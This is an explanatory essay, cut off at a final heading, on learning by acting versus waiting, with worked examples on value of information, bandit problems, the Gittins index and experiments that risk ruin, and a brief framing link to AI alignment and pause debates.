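# Learning that comes only from acting: experimentation, risk and the value of waiting

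## Learning by acting and learning by waiting

In learning by acting, how much a decision maker learns depends on what they do. A gambler discovers how often a slot machine pays by putting coins into it. In learning by waiting, information arrives over time whatever anyone does. A voter finds out who won an election by waiting for the count. Economists also call learning by acting endogenous or active, and learning by waiting exogenous or passive.

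The difference matters most when the action is risky. A cautious person can wait and decide later with better information if knowledge comes with time, but waiting teaches them nothing if knowledge comes only from the risky action. Statisticians, engineers and economists have modelled such choices since the mid-twentieth century. Two claims about artificial intelligence rest on the same distinction. One is that people can learn to align AI systems (to make their aims and conduct match what developers and users intend) only by building more capable ones. The other is that a pause in AI development would provide more time but no more knowledge.

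### One pump, two sources of news

A farmer owns a second-hand irrigation pump with two seasons of life left in it. The pump is either sound or faulty. A sound pump adds $1,000 a season to the farm's income on average, and a faulty one costs $1,000 a season in repairs and lost crops. If she leaves it in the barn, it earns and costs nothing. She can start or stop using it at the beginning of either season. From what she knows of the seller, she thinks there is a 40% chance the pump is sound. This is her prior belief, the probability she gives to a hypothesis before seeing new evidence.

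On that belief, using the pump for one season has an expected value of 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 1,000 = −200 dollars, so it is not worth using if only that season counts.

But running it is also an experiment, an action taken at least partly for the information it yields. Suppose a sound pump gets through a season without a stoppage 90% of the time, and a faulty one 15% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior belief, the probability after the evidence. It takes the chance that the hypothesis is true and the evidence appears, and divides it by the total chance that the evidence appears:

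P(sound, given a clean season) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.36 / 0.45 = 80%

The same calculation for a season with a stoppage gives 0.04 / 0.55, or about 7%. At 80%, another season's use is worth 600 dollars on average, so the farmer would carry on, but at 7% it would lose about 855 dollars, so she would stop. A clean season has a 45% chance, so being able to choose well in the second season is worth 0.45 × 600 = 270 dollars.

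That money is a year away, and people usually discount later gains, meaning they value them less than present ones, if only because money in hand can earn interest. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next season is worth 90 cents now, so the 270 dollars are worth 243.

Assume first that the farmer can learn about the pump only by running it. Running it now is worth −200 + 243 = 43 dollars. If she leaves it idle, next spring she will hold the same 40% belief and face the same expected loss of 200, so she will never run it. She should therefore run it now, even though she expects to lose money this season.

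Now suppose that the maker will publish a test of the same batch before next season, that this test will be as informative as her own trial, and that her trial would add nothing to it. She then gains the 243 dollars without the 200 dollar loss by leaving the pump alone.

| First move | News comes only from use | News comes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Run the pump now | +43 | +43 |
| Leave it for a season | 0 | +243 |

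The best first move differs between the two columns, even though the pump, the odds and the money are the same. The margin in favour of the trial is small and depends on how much the farmer values later seasons. If she valued next season's dollar at less than about 74 cents, she would not pay for the trial. Experiments are worth more to people who have longer to use the results. If the pump had two seasons left after the trial instead of one, the trial would be worth at least 262 dollars.

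### What makes information worth having

In this example, the value of information is 270 dollars. This is what the farmer can expect to gain if she chooses next season knowing the trial's result, minus what she can expect from her best choice without it, which is zero. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, distinguish two versions of the idea. The expected value of perfect information is the benefit of removing all doubt, which for the pump is 400 dollars, a 40% chance of gaining 1,000. The expected value of sample information is the benefit of one particular, fallible study, which here is 270 dollars. They consider a study worthwhile if its sample information is worth more than the study costs. The farmer's trial passes that test, with a value of 243 dollars against an expected loss of 200, which takes the place of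 a research budget.

Information has value only if some possible result would change a later choice. Suppose the farmer had begun 90% sure that the pump was sound. A stoppage would cut her confidence to about 51%, but running the pump would still have a slightly positive expected value, so she would run it anyway and the news would be worth nothing to her. With these payoffs, the trial has value only if her prior lies between about 14% and 89%. Below that range she would not use the pump even after a clean season, and above it she would keep using it even after a stoppage.

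It is a theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The best-known proof is I. J. Good's, from 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, adds that Frank Ramsey knew the result too, though he never published it. The proof is short. Someone who chooses before the result picks the act with the best average over all results. Someone who chooses after it picks the best act for each result, and the average is taken over those. In symbols, with E for the average over results r and U(a, r) for the expected utility of act a once r is known:

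E[max over a of U(a, r)] ≥ max over a of E[U(a, r)]

Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain from learning is zero if every result leads to the same act, which is the same as the earlier rule about changed choices.

The guarantee holds only on average. In 9 cases out of 100 the farmer's pump is faulty but still runs cleanly, and the evidence leads her into a loss she would otherwise have avoided. The theorem also needs precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that the result does not hold in general for someone who can say only that the chance lies between 20% and 60%, at least under the existing decision theories it treats as plausible.

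A different assumption matters more for risky experiments. Skyrms points out that the proof assumes that the experiment leaves the world as it was, with equivalent acts available afterwards. He illustrates how this assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the match is needed, Costello is asked whether he is sure it is dry, and he says yes, he lit it a little while ago. His test gave him the information he wanted but used up the match.

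### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether to act or wait often conflate three questions: whether the decision maker must act to get the information, whether she can undo the action, and whether she can survive a bad result. The answers vary independently.

| Choice | Does the news depend on acting? | Can one undo the act? | Can one survive a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a new restaurant | Yes | Yes, by going elsewhere next time | Yes |
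| Getting a tattoo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Walking out on a frozen pond to see how far the ice holds | Yes | Yes, while the ice holds | No |
| Eating a wild mushroom whose poison would take days to act | Yes | No | No |
| Taking a cancellable electricity contract before winter prices are known | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selling a house before the council announces the route of a new road | No | No | Yes |
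| Starting over a mountain pass before the avalanche bulletin | No | Yes, by turning back in time | No |

Whether the information depends on the action is a question of fact, and people can get it wrong. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accept that the case for some development of wild land is stronger if only development can reveal its consequences, and they ask how often that is true. A company probably has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California, but biologists can study a forest's plants for medicinal uses without clearing it. Fisher and Hanemann thought that cases like the forest were often more relevant to conservation.

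They call the forest case "independent learning", but it involves more than waiting. The knowledge does not depend on clearing the land, but somebody still has to pay for the research and carry it out. Similarly, the farmer could hire a mechanic to test the pump on a bench, which is also learning by acting but is safer than irrigating a crop with it. So the claim that knowledge comes only from a risky action means that neither time alone nor any safer action will provide it, and evidence that time alone will not is no evidence that a safer action will not.

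One project can involve both kinds of learning. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* studies irreversible projects that take time to complete. It distinguishes uncertainty about how much time, effort and material a project will need, which only doing the work resolves, from uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not the firm builds. Uncertainty about what the project will need favours starting, because the first stage gives the firm information about the rest, while uncertainty about prices favours waiting.

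A decision maker can also overlook the chance to learn by acting. *The Treatment of Uncertainty and Learning in the Economics of Natural Resource* (LaRiviere, Kling and colleagues, 2018) describes a "passive" manager of fisheries or pollution who revises her beliefs as data come in but chooses each action as if it had no effect on what she will learn. A passive farmer would see the expected loss of 200 dollars, leave the pump in the barn and never find out. The informative action need not be the bold one. LaRiviere and colleagues mention that a manager may learn how a fish stock behaves by closing the fishery for a while.

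The farmer could stop after one season. Suppose instead that she is considering ten small pumps, each carrying a tenth of the stakes, and that any pump she installs has to run for as long as it lasts. The pumps come from a single batch, so they are either all sound or all faulty. She is also more hopeful than before, with a prior of 60% that they are sound, which makes the full set worth 200 dollars a season on average. Installing all ten now is worth 200 + 180 = 380 dollars. If the maker's test is coming anyway, waiting for it is worth 432. She should wait even though the pumps are probably sound, because a bad report would let her avoid a mistake she could not reverse.

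Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher established this result in 1974 with a two-period model of land development, and economists now also use this form of model for the adoption of AI. The quasi-option value of an irreversible choice is the gain from delaying it until more is known, which is 52 dollars here. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that delay brings no gain if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Fisher and Hanemann stress that even when the quasi-option value is positive, the benefits of acting at once may still be larger.

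If a farmer can learn about the pumps only by installing one, she has no reason to wait. A season's delay would leave the hopeful farmer with 180 dollars instead of 380. She does better still by installing one pump, watching it for a season and adding the other nine only if it runs cleanly. That plan is worth about 427 dollars if she can learn as much from one pump as from ten. It also suits the doubtful farmer, whose prior is 40%. The plan is worth about 181 dollars to her, while ten permanent pumps would lose 380 dollars and none would earn nothing. The chance to test therefore leads both farmers to start with one pump, when otherwise the hopeful farmer would install ten and the doubtful farmer none.

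Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, also find that learning by acting can favor intermediate choices. In their model, developing more land raises the chance of learning its worth. When information can come only from outside, the planner develops all of the land or none. When development can also produce information, she often develops only part of it, so the chance to test can lead her to preserve more than she otherwise would.

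The best choice then depends on how much a small trial reveals. Suppose a single pump might not yield a clear report. The doubtful farmer should still install it if the chance of a report is above about 17%. The hopeful farmer gives up more by holding back the other nine pumps, so a trial with one is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 79%. Fisher and Hanemann call the relation between the amount of development and the amount learned the "information production function", and argue that the policy conclusions depend on its shape.

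In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) study a case in which learning speeds up gradually as an investor commits more money. She doesn't know the project's worth and cannot withdraw what she puts in. An outsider sees only noisy public information, but each further investment gives her more precise information, as when a larger shareholder in a start-up gains access to board meetings. Under certain conditions on how quickly precision increases with investment, she does best to invest gradually, adding money only when her belief in the project reaches a new high and holding her existing stake after bad news. Ekström and colleagues call this "learning-by-doing", a phrase that more often means a fall in production costs as experience accumulates, and suggest "learning-faster-by-doing" as an alternative.

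Many actions can be undone, but not freely. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2024) models a buyer who can read reviews of a new product, buy it, learn more by using it, and return it for a fee. Because she can return it, she studies it less before buying. A low fee leads her to make her first choice sooner and do more of her learning after the purchase, while a high fee makes her lean toward a familiar product instead.

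Being able to survive a bad result is different from being able to undo the act. A tattoo is permanent but harmless. A step onto the ice is easy to take back until the ice breaks, and the result is then ruin, a loss that leaves no further choices. The farmer's trial was valuable only because it could inform her choice for the second season, so a trial that might end her farming for good needs a different calculation. The mushroom's effects are also delayed, so someone who feels well an hour after eating it has learned very little.

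## Bandit problems: how much to pay for information

The farmer with the pump faces a small bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. In a multi-armed bandit, a gambler chooses among several machines, which statisticians call arms, without knowing how well each one pays. At each turn she plays one arm and sees only that arm's payoff. She wants the largest possible total, and she usually discounts later payoffs.

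On each turn she can exploit what she knows by playing the arm with the best record so far, or explore by playing an arm she knows less about, in case it is better. The mathematician Peter Whittle, quoted in Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, called this "a conflict evident in all human action: information versus immediate payoff".

*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to Thompson, a Yale biostatistician who proposed in 1933 that doctors use the early results of a trial, however limited, to decide how to treat the next patients. According to Whittle, Allied analysts spent so much time on the problem during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany to occupy German analysts too. The mathematician Herbert Robbins stated it again in 1952, apparently without knowing of Thompson's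 work.

### A safe arm and a risky one

Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, solve a version with two arms and an endless future. The safe arm pays a known amount s per unit of time. The risky arm is either good or bad. A bad one never pays anything. A good one pays lump sums at random moments, at an average rate of λ per unit of time, and these are worth g per unit of time on average, where g is larger than s. A single success therefore proves that the arm is good. Until one comes, the player cannot tell a bad arm from a good arm that has not paid yet, and her hopes sink as the silence goes on. (In other problems the informative event is a failure, and silence raises hope instead.)

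Suppose a chemist owns a small laboratory. She can earn $1 million a year from contract testing, or she can put her staff on a new line of research. If the line is good, it will yield a discovery every five years on average, each worth $10 million. So s is 1 and g is 2, both in millions of dollars a year, and λ is 0.2 discoveries a year. She discounts the future at r = 10% a year. The ratio μ = r/λ, here 0.5, compares her impatience with the speed at which a good line produces discoveries.

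If the chemist cared only about this year's income, she would compare s with gp, where p is her belief that the line is good. She would do research only if p were above the myopic cutoff, s/g, which is 50% here. If she also cares about later years, she will accept a lower p, because after a discovery she would know what to do from then on.

To find out how much worse, suppose that her belief has fallen to the exact point p* at which she is indifferent between stopping now and continuing for one more short moment, dt. Continuing costs her (s − gp*)dt in expected income. In return she has a chance of λp*dt of making a discovery, which would raise her income from s to g for good. A permanent gain of g − s is worth (g − s)/r today. If no discovery comes, she stops, and has lost only that moment's income. At the cutoff the cost equals the gain:

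s − gp* = λp*(g − s)/r = p*(g − s)/μ

Solving for p* gives the formula that Cripps and colleagues derive:

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

With the chemist's numbers, this is 0.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 25%. She should continue the research when her belief is between 25% and 50%, even though at each moment she expects to earn less from it than from contract work.

One can check the result by choosing the stopping date directly. Suppose she starts with a belief p₀ and plans to do research until date T unless a discovery comes first. As an average yearly income, the plan is worth

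p₀[g − (g − s)e^(−(r+λ)T)] + (1 − p₀)s·e^(−rT)

The first part is the value if the line is good. She then earns g on average, less what she loses if she has heard nothing by T and drops it. The second part is the value if the line is bad, in which case she earns nothing until T and s afterwards. At the best T, a small delay doesn't change the total, and the odds against the line have risen to (μ + 1)(g − s)/(μs). Here the odds are 3 to 1, which is again a 25% belief that the line is good.

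Suppose she starts out 50% sure the line is good. After t years without a discovery, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds against it by e^(λt). The odds start even and reach the cutoff of 3 to 1 after ln 3/λ years, or about five and a half. She gives up a good line a third of the time, because that is the chance, e^(−λt), that it yields nothing before the cutoff.

Her plan is still the best available. It is worth about $1.19 million a year, compared with $1 million if she never tried the research or committed to it permanently. If she knew at the outset whether the line of research was good, she could expect $1.5 million a year. She loses the difference of $310,000 a year because she can only find out by doing the work.

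Patience reduces the mistakes but never removes them. In the table, the chemist's payoffs and her starting belief of 50% stay the same, and only her discount rate changes.

| Discount rate | μ | Cutoff belief | Years of fruitless research before she stops | Chance of dropping a good line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 40% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 25% | 5.5 | 33% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 8.3% | 12 | 9% |
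| 0.2% | 0.01 | 1% | 23 | 1% |

### Stopping for good on a wrong belief

When the chemist goes back to contract work, she stops receiving evidence about the research, so her belief stays at 25% and she still has the same reason not to resume. She has reasoned correctly throughout, since a quarter of the lines of research that such a chemist drops are good, but she will never learn which ones.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, brought the idea into economics with a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and can learn only by charging different prices. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, recount his result that a seller choosing from a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even when following the best possible policy.

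A seller can also stop learning while still making sales. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a customer buys at price p with a probability of either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller does not know which. At a price of 1 both formulas give 50%, so neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for one over the other, and a seller who stays at that price never learns which is right. He would earn about 9% more at the best price for the first formula, or 7% more at the best price for the second, but he does not know whether to lower the price or raise it. Harrison and colleagues show that sellers can end up at such a price if they always choose what looks most profitable for the next sale, which is common practice in commercial pricing. McLennan had found in 1984 that this can happen even under the best policy for a seller who discounts the future. Harrison and colleagues propose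 adjusting the short-sighted rule so that the seller avoids uninformative prices, which keeps the total expected loss from ignorance below a fixed amount however many customers come.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much wider class of problems. They found that under general conditions a decision maker's beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth, even under the best policy. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed that discounting produces incomplete learning in bandit problems generally. Someone who values distant payoffs less will at some point find that she would lose more from another trial than the knowledge would be worth to her.

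We would therefore expect the losses to shrink as people become more patient, as they do in the chemist's table. It was already known that the loss, averaged over everything the learner thinks possible, goes to zero as patience grows. But that average can hide large losses in cases she thinks unlikely. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, Fudenberg and He (2026) proved that, for a broad class of prior beliefs, even the worst-case loss goes to zero. They generated the proofs using the AI models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

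The worst case matters because other people may choose the facts a learner is trying to discover. For example, a manufacturer decides how good to make a product knowing how willing buyers are to try it. In one of Fudenberg and He's examples, the most profitable quality is close to zero when buyers and the manufacturer are very impatient, and rises towards one half as they become patient.

The result needs its condition on prior beliefs. Fudenberg and He construct a prior for an ordinary bandit under which every optimal policy plays an inferior arm forever in one state of the world. This prior puts positive probability on a single value instead of spreading it smoothly.

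### Many arms and the Gittins index

With several risky arms the problem looks far harder, because the value of trying one depends on what the gambler could do with the others afterwards. John Gittins and David Jones presented the solution in 1972 and published it in 1974. Whittle liked to tell of an eminent colleague who, on hearing that the problem had been solved, replied that it was "not of such a nature that it *can* be solved". The solution gives each arm a score that depends on that arm alone, and the best policy is always to play the arm with the highest score.

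The score, now called the Gittins index, is the sure income that would make a player indifferent between taking it for ever and starting on the arm, with the right to switch to the sure income whenever she likes. The chemist's cutoff already contains this comparison. Instead of asking what belief makes her indifferent at a given contract income, one can ask what contract income makes her indifferent at a given belief. Rearranging the cutoff formula gives

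G(p) = (1 + μ)gp / (μ + p)

At a belief of 50%, the research line brings in an average of $1 million a year, but its index is $1.5 million, so she should prefer it to any contract that pays less than $1.5 million. The extra half million is the value of being able to learn and then choose again. At a belief of 25%, the index has fallen to $1 million, which is why she stops there.

For an arm of any kind, the index is the highest ratio that a player can reach, over all rules for when to stop, between the discounted payoff she expects before stopping and the discounted time she expects to spend:

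G = max over stopping rules of E[discounted payoff until stopping] / E[discounted time until stopping]

An arm with a worse record can have the higher index. Weber compares two drugs when doctors treat patients one after another and count a success with each patient as worth a tenth less than one with the patient before. The first drug has cured two of five patients, and the second six of thirteen. If every cure rate was equally likely beforehand, the estimated rates are 43% and 47%. Both indices are a little above 0.51, but the first drug's is higher because doctors know less about it and have more to gain from learning how well it works. The next patient should therefore get the first drug, even though its estimated cure rate is lower.

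Weber presents a proof set in an imaginary casino, where the owner charges for each play. The owner sets the charge for each arm at the highest price at which a gambler would still start playing it. This charge is the Gittins index. Whenever bad results would make the gambler quit an arm, the owner lowers its charge just enough to keep her playing, and he never raises it again. On these terms, her expected winnings cannot exceed the charges she expects to pay, whatever policy she follows.

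The charges on each arm never rise. Suppose one arm's charges are 10, 10, 9, 5 and another's are 20, 15, 7, 4. Because of discounting, the total is largest if she pays the biggest charges first, in the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4. She does this by always playing the arm with the highest current charge. That policy also lets her break even, since she never leaves an arm while it is still worth more than its charge. Her winnings equal the largest amount anyone could pay in charges, and no other policy can win more.

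Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, show how the rule differs from looking one step ahead. A player has found a prize of 10 and may open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each, keeping only the best prize. The first box has a one-half chance of holding 14, the second has a one-fifth chance of holding 18, and each is otherwise empty. If she could open only one, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But the second has the higher index, 13 against 12, and she does best to open it first, then open the other only if the second is empty. That plan is worth 11.4 on average, and the reverse order 11.3. The second box goes first because finding 18 would save her the cost of opening the other.

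The theorem needs several conditions. The player works on one arm at a time, and the other arms stay unchanged. She discounts at a constant rate with no final date, although Scully and Terenin also cover undiscounted searches that end when she takes a prize. She knows the probabilities that govern each arm, or at least has a prior over them. The arms are independent, so a result on one tells her nothing about another. The farmer's ten pumps from a single batch would break this condition. Hiring also breaks it, because one employee's performance is evidence about others with similar training, as Francetich and Kreps (2023) point out in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*. Francetich and Kreps regard most problems of choosing a set of items in this way as unsolvable once there are four or more to choose from, and expect real decision makers to use rules of thumb.

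Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile", but they argue that the index is still a good guide in many problems where it is not optimal. They apply it to Bayesian optimization, in which an engineer looks for the best design through a series of costly tests, and to scheduling computer jobs so that few wait very long. The index performs well in both.

### Regret and rules that keep exploring

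The Gittins approach starts from a prior belief and a discount rate. Robbins wanted a rule that would work without either, and according to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), his 1952 paper introduced regret, the measure that most later researchers have used. Regret is the difference between what a player would have earned by playing the best arm every time and what she actually earned. It grows in proportion to the number of plays if she never finds the best arm, but more and more slowly if she finds it and mostly stays with it.

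In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved how slowly it can grow. Their bound applies to every rule that does reasonably well in all bandit problems of a given type, which excludes rules that merely happen to favour the right arm. For two arms that either pay 1 or nothing, with success rates a for the worse and b for the better, such a rule must play the worse arm at least about ln n / D times in n plays, when n is large. Here D measures how easily data from the worse arm reveal that it is not as good as the better one:

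D = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With success rates of 50% and 60%, D is about 0.02, so the player must try the worse arm about 450 times in 10,000 plays. In a million plays, she needs to try it only about 680 times. If the better arm succeeds 90% of the time, 18 plays of the worse arm in 10,000 are enough. Arms with similar success rates take far longer to tell apart, but each play of the worse one then loses less.

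The bound also means that a good rule never stops exploring altogether. The player keeps returning to the arm that looks worse, at longer and longer intervals. The chemist does the opposite because her aim is different. Jacko explains that researchers in Robbins's tradition put finding the better arm first and consider the payoffs lost in finding it second, while those who follow Gittins use the discount rate to determine how much learning is worth. The chemist gives up because the payoffs that further research might bring lie too far in the future to matter much to her, whereas a payoff in the millionth round counts as much toward regret as one in the first.

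Two simple families of rules come close to the bound. In the first, called upper confidence bounds, the player scores each arm by its average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the arm with the highest score. In a common version the bonus is √(2 ln t / m), where t is the number of plays so far and m is the number on that arm. Suppose that after 100 plays one arm has paid 60% of the time in 80 tries and another has paid 50% of the time in 20. Their scores are about 0.94 and 1.18, so she plays the second. Its bonus shrinks as she plays it, and she will keep returning to it only if its payoffs hold up. Because she treats each arm as if it were as good as the evidence plausibly allows, she either earns well or soon learns that the arm is worse than she assumed.

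Thompson proposed the other rule in 1933. The player draws a random value for each arm from her current beliefs about it and plays the arm with the highest draw, so she plays each arm with the probability she assigns to its being the best. A chemist who followed Thompson sampling would give the research line half her time when she thought it 50% likely to be good, a quarter at 25%, and less as her belief fell further, but she would never stop entirely. She would eventually make a discovery if the line were good, but would keep losing a little contract income forever if it were bad.

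Companies use such methods to choose advertisements and web page designs, where each trial is cheap and the result arrives at once. Thompson had medical trials in mind, where the idea has met more resistance. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) quotes three statisticians who attribute the dispute to disagreement over what a trial is for. A bandit design is meant to treat patients well during the trial as well as after it, and not everyone accepts that goal. Jacko reports that doctors are nonetheless using such designs in a growing number of trials, mainly for cancers in which genetic markers divide patients into small groups.

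### Where the standard model stops

In a standard bandit, the arms stay the same and only the player's knowledge of them changes. A bandit is called restless if its arms can change while nobody plays them. If a bad research line can turn good, say because other scientists invent a better instrument, the chemist may grow more optimistic about it again during her years of contract work, and stopping need not be permanent. But waiting alone may not bring her close to certainty. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) gives conditions under which a player approaches certainty only if she spends an unlimited total time on the risky arm.

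The model also assumes that playing an arm does not alter its odds or anyone else's behaviour. This fails for commuters trying different roads, because they create the traffic whose delays they are trying to learn. Fudenberg and He include this case and find that, as drivers become patient and long-lived, traffic settles close to the pattern in which nobody could expect a quicker trip by another route. The assumption may also fail because other people resist the experiment. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, a buyer realises that if she accepts a high price today, the seller will learn to charge more tomorrow, so she has a reason to refuse. The seller's best choice is then often to set prices that reveal nothing to him.

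The cutoff formula also assumes that the player can survive any loss. At worst, the chemist forgoes about $5.5 million in contract fees and returns to where she started. The formula doesn't account for an experiment that could bankrupt her or burn down the laboratory. *On Learning and Information Acquisition with Respect to Future* partly relaxes this assumption by allowing arms to become permanently unavailable, and the Gittins rule is then no longer optimal in general.

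The omission is more serious for rules that keep exploring. Their guarantees concern the total over a long game, which they achieve by returning to every arm many times. Suppose the worse arm in the earlier example, which needed about 450 of the 10,000 plays, also carried a 1% chance of ending the game at each play. A player who tried it 450 times would have about a 1% chance of still being in the game.

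## When an experiment can end in ruin

The chemist in the last section was waiting for a discovery that would prove her research worthwhile, and every year without one lowered her hopes. People who try out new equipment are usually watching for failures instead. A failure lowers their confidence in the equipment, and each year without one raises it.

Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* (2015) solves the bandit problem for this case. Their example is the lithium-ion battery, which aircraft makers wanted to use because it is lighter than the nickel-cadmium kind. After investigators suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing several fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

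Suppose a ferry company has a proven engine that burns $1 million more fuel a year than a new type. A good new engine never breaks down, while a bad one breaks down once every two years on average, at a cost of $4 million each time. The company discounts the future at 10% a year. In symbols, s = 1 and h = 4 (both in millions of dollars), λ = 0.5 breakdowns a year, and r = 0.1.

The company can fit the new engine and switch back for good at the first breakdown. If the engine is good, this plan costs nothing. If it is bad, the first breakdown comes at a random date, and a dollar due on that date is worth λ/(λ + r) today on average, or five-sixths of a dollar. The company then pays for the breakdown and goes back to buying the extra fuel. With q for the chance that the engine is bad, the average yearly cost is

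q × λ/(λ + r) × (rh + s) = q × 5/6 × 1.4 ≈ 1.17q

The proven engine costs 1, so the company should try the new one if q is below about 86%. If it cared only about the current year, it would try the new one only if q were below 50%.

Once the company starts using the new engine, it continues until the first breakdown, because each year without one moves its belief further from the cutoff. If it begins 60% sure that the engine is bad, it will be 36% sure after two years without a breakdown and 11% sure after five. Unlike the chemist, who sometimes gave up a good line of research, the ferry company never gives up a good engine once it has fitted one. Its lasting mistake would be never to fit a good engine at all. If it starts out 90% sure that the new engine is bad, it keeps the old one and learns nothing more.

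### When the first failure is the last

Keller and Rady split the cost of the plan into two parts. Committing to the new engine for good, even if it breaks down, would cost λhq, or 2q. Being able to switch back after bad news saves about 0.83q of that. At a 60% chance of a bad engine, committing would cost $1.2 million a year, more than the proven engine. The option to switch back saves $0.5 million of that, which makes the trial the cheapest plan.

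Now suppose that a breakdown would bankrupt the company. It earns $3 million a year before paying for any extra fuel, and losing that income for good is equivalent to losing $30 million on the day of the breakdown. The expected cost of using the new engine becomes q × 5/6 × 3, or 2.5q.

| Plan, at a 60% chance of a bad engine | Yearly cost if the company can repair a breakdown | Yearly cost if a breakdown ends the company |
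|---|---|---|
| Keep the proven engine | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Commit to the new engine for good | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Use the new engine until it first breaks down | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |

When a breakdown is final, the last two plans cost the same, whatever the numbers. The first voyage can end only in survival or ruin, and ruin leaves the company with no choices. Its plan therefore consists only of what it will do for as long as it survives, and it can fix that before the voyage without losing anything. "Try it, and carry on if we survive" leads to the same outcome as "use it for good", whether the engine is good or bad.

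The company learns something by surviving, and after five quiet years it has reason to feel safer. A later section discusses how much reason. But the information has no value for its decisions, because only ruin would make the company switch back, and by then it would be unable to.

A trial that could end in ruin is therefore worthwhile only if fully committing to the new engine would be. It can still meet that test. If the chance that the new engine is bad is 30%, using it costs $0.75 million a year on average, against $1 million for the old one. The trial is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 40%, compared with 86% when the company could repair a breakdown. The cutoff would be even lower if the company cared about more than money, such as the risk of passengers drowning.

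A compromise can be worse than either extreme. If the chance of a bad engine were 30%, trying the new engine for a year and then returning to the old one whatever happened would cost about $1.14 million a year. The company would run the new engine while the risk was highest, then give up the fuel savings that might have justified that risk.

### What makes a trial worthwhile again

The argument holds only if survival and ruin are the only possible signals, but a near miss is also a signal. Suppose that 60% of bad engines overheat harmlessly before they fail, and that good ones never overheat. If the new engine has a 60% chance of being bad, using it until it overheats costs an average of $0.9 million a year, compared with $1 million for the proven engine. If the company kept using the new engine after each warning, and later failures gave warning equally often, the average would be $1.2 million.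 With these numbers, a trial is worthwhile if more than half of bad engines overheat before they fail.

A partial failure also leaves a company in business and able to choose what to do next. Keller and Rady study a second case in which good machines sometimes break down too, so one breakdown is evidence that a machine is bad, but not proof. If a good engine fails once in ten years and a bad one once in two, each failure multiplies the odds that the engine is bad by five. A company that was 20% sure the engine was bad would be 56% sure after one breakdown. Whether it should switch depends on the costs.

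A company with ten ships could fit the new engine in one of them. A bad engine would fail within five years 92% of the time, and the company would then lose one ship instead of all ten. This helps only if the small trial can reveal the danger to the whole fleet. If the engine fails only in winter storms, a summer trial on a sheltered route won't reveal the fault.

People can also learn about a risk without taking it themselves. Firms can learn from a rival's bankruptcy, and an engineer may be able to find the fault on a test bench.

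### Why optimism fails

Many bandit algorithms, including the upper confidence bounds from the last section, work because a player who overrates an arm soon finds out. But if a bad arm can end the game, she may never get to correct her mistake.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) models a setting where gains have a fixed ceiling but losses can be of any size, and where acting may do more harm the less familiar the situation is. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an algorithm that acts in the first round regardless of the situation can have an infinite expected loss. Standard bandit algorithms start in a similar way, by trying every arm once.

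Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a broader result about agents whose choices are guaranteed to approach the best available in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This requirement is modest in one respect, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its present position. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets the requirement if it does as well as anyone could in the trap.

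Even so, such an agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it gives one up after ten attempts. What it has seen is still consistent with a world in which the eleventh attempt would have brought the highest reward for ever after. To be sure of doing well in that world too, it has to make the eleventh attempt, and the same reasoning applies to the twelfth. If a course of action has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. With probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it can no longer do anything that would destroy it. The proof assumes that the agent can never reach a point in the real environment where it gets near-maximal rewards for ever, since it could then stop exploring.

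*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any agent that nobody resets after a failure, if every step carries at least a fixed chance of irreversible failure. The conclusion does not follow if the risk shrinks fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each step, the total risk stays below 2% however long the agent continues.

### Asking a mentor

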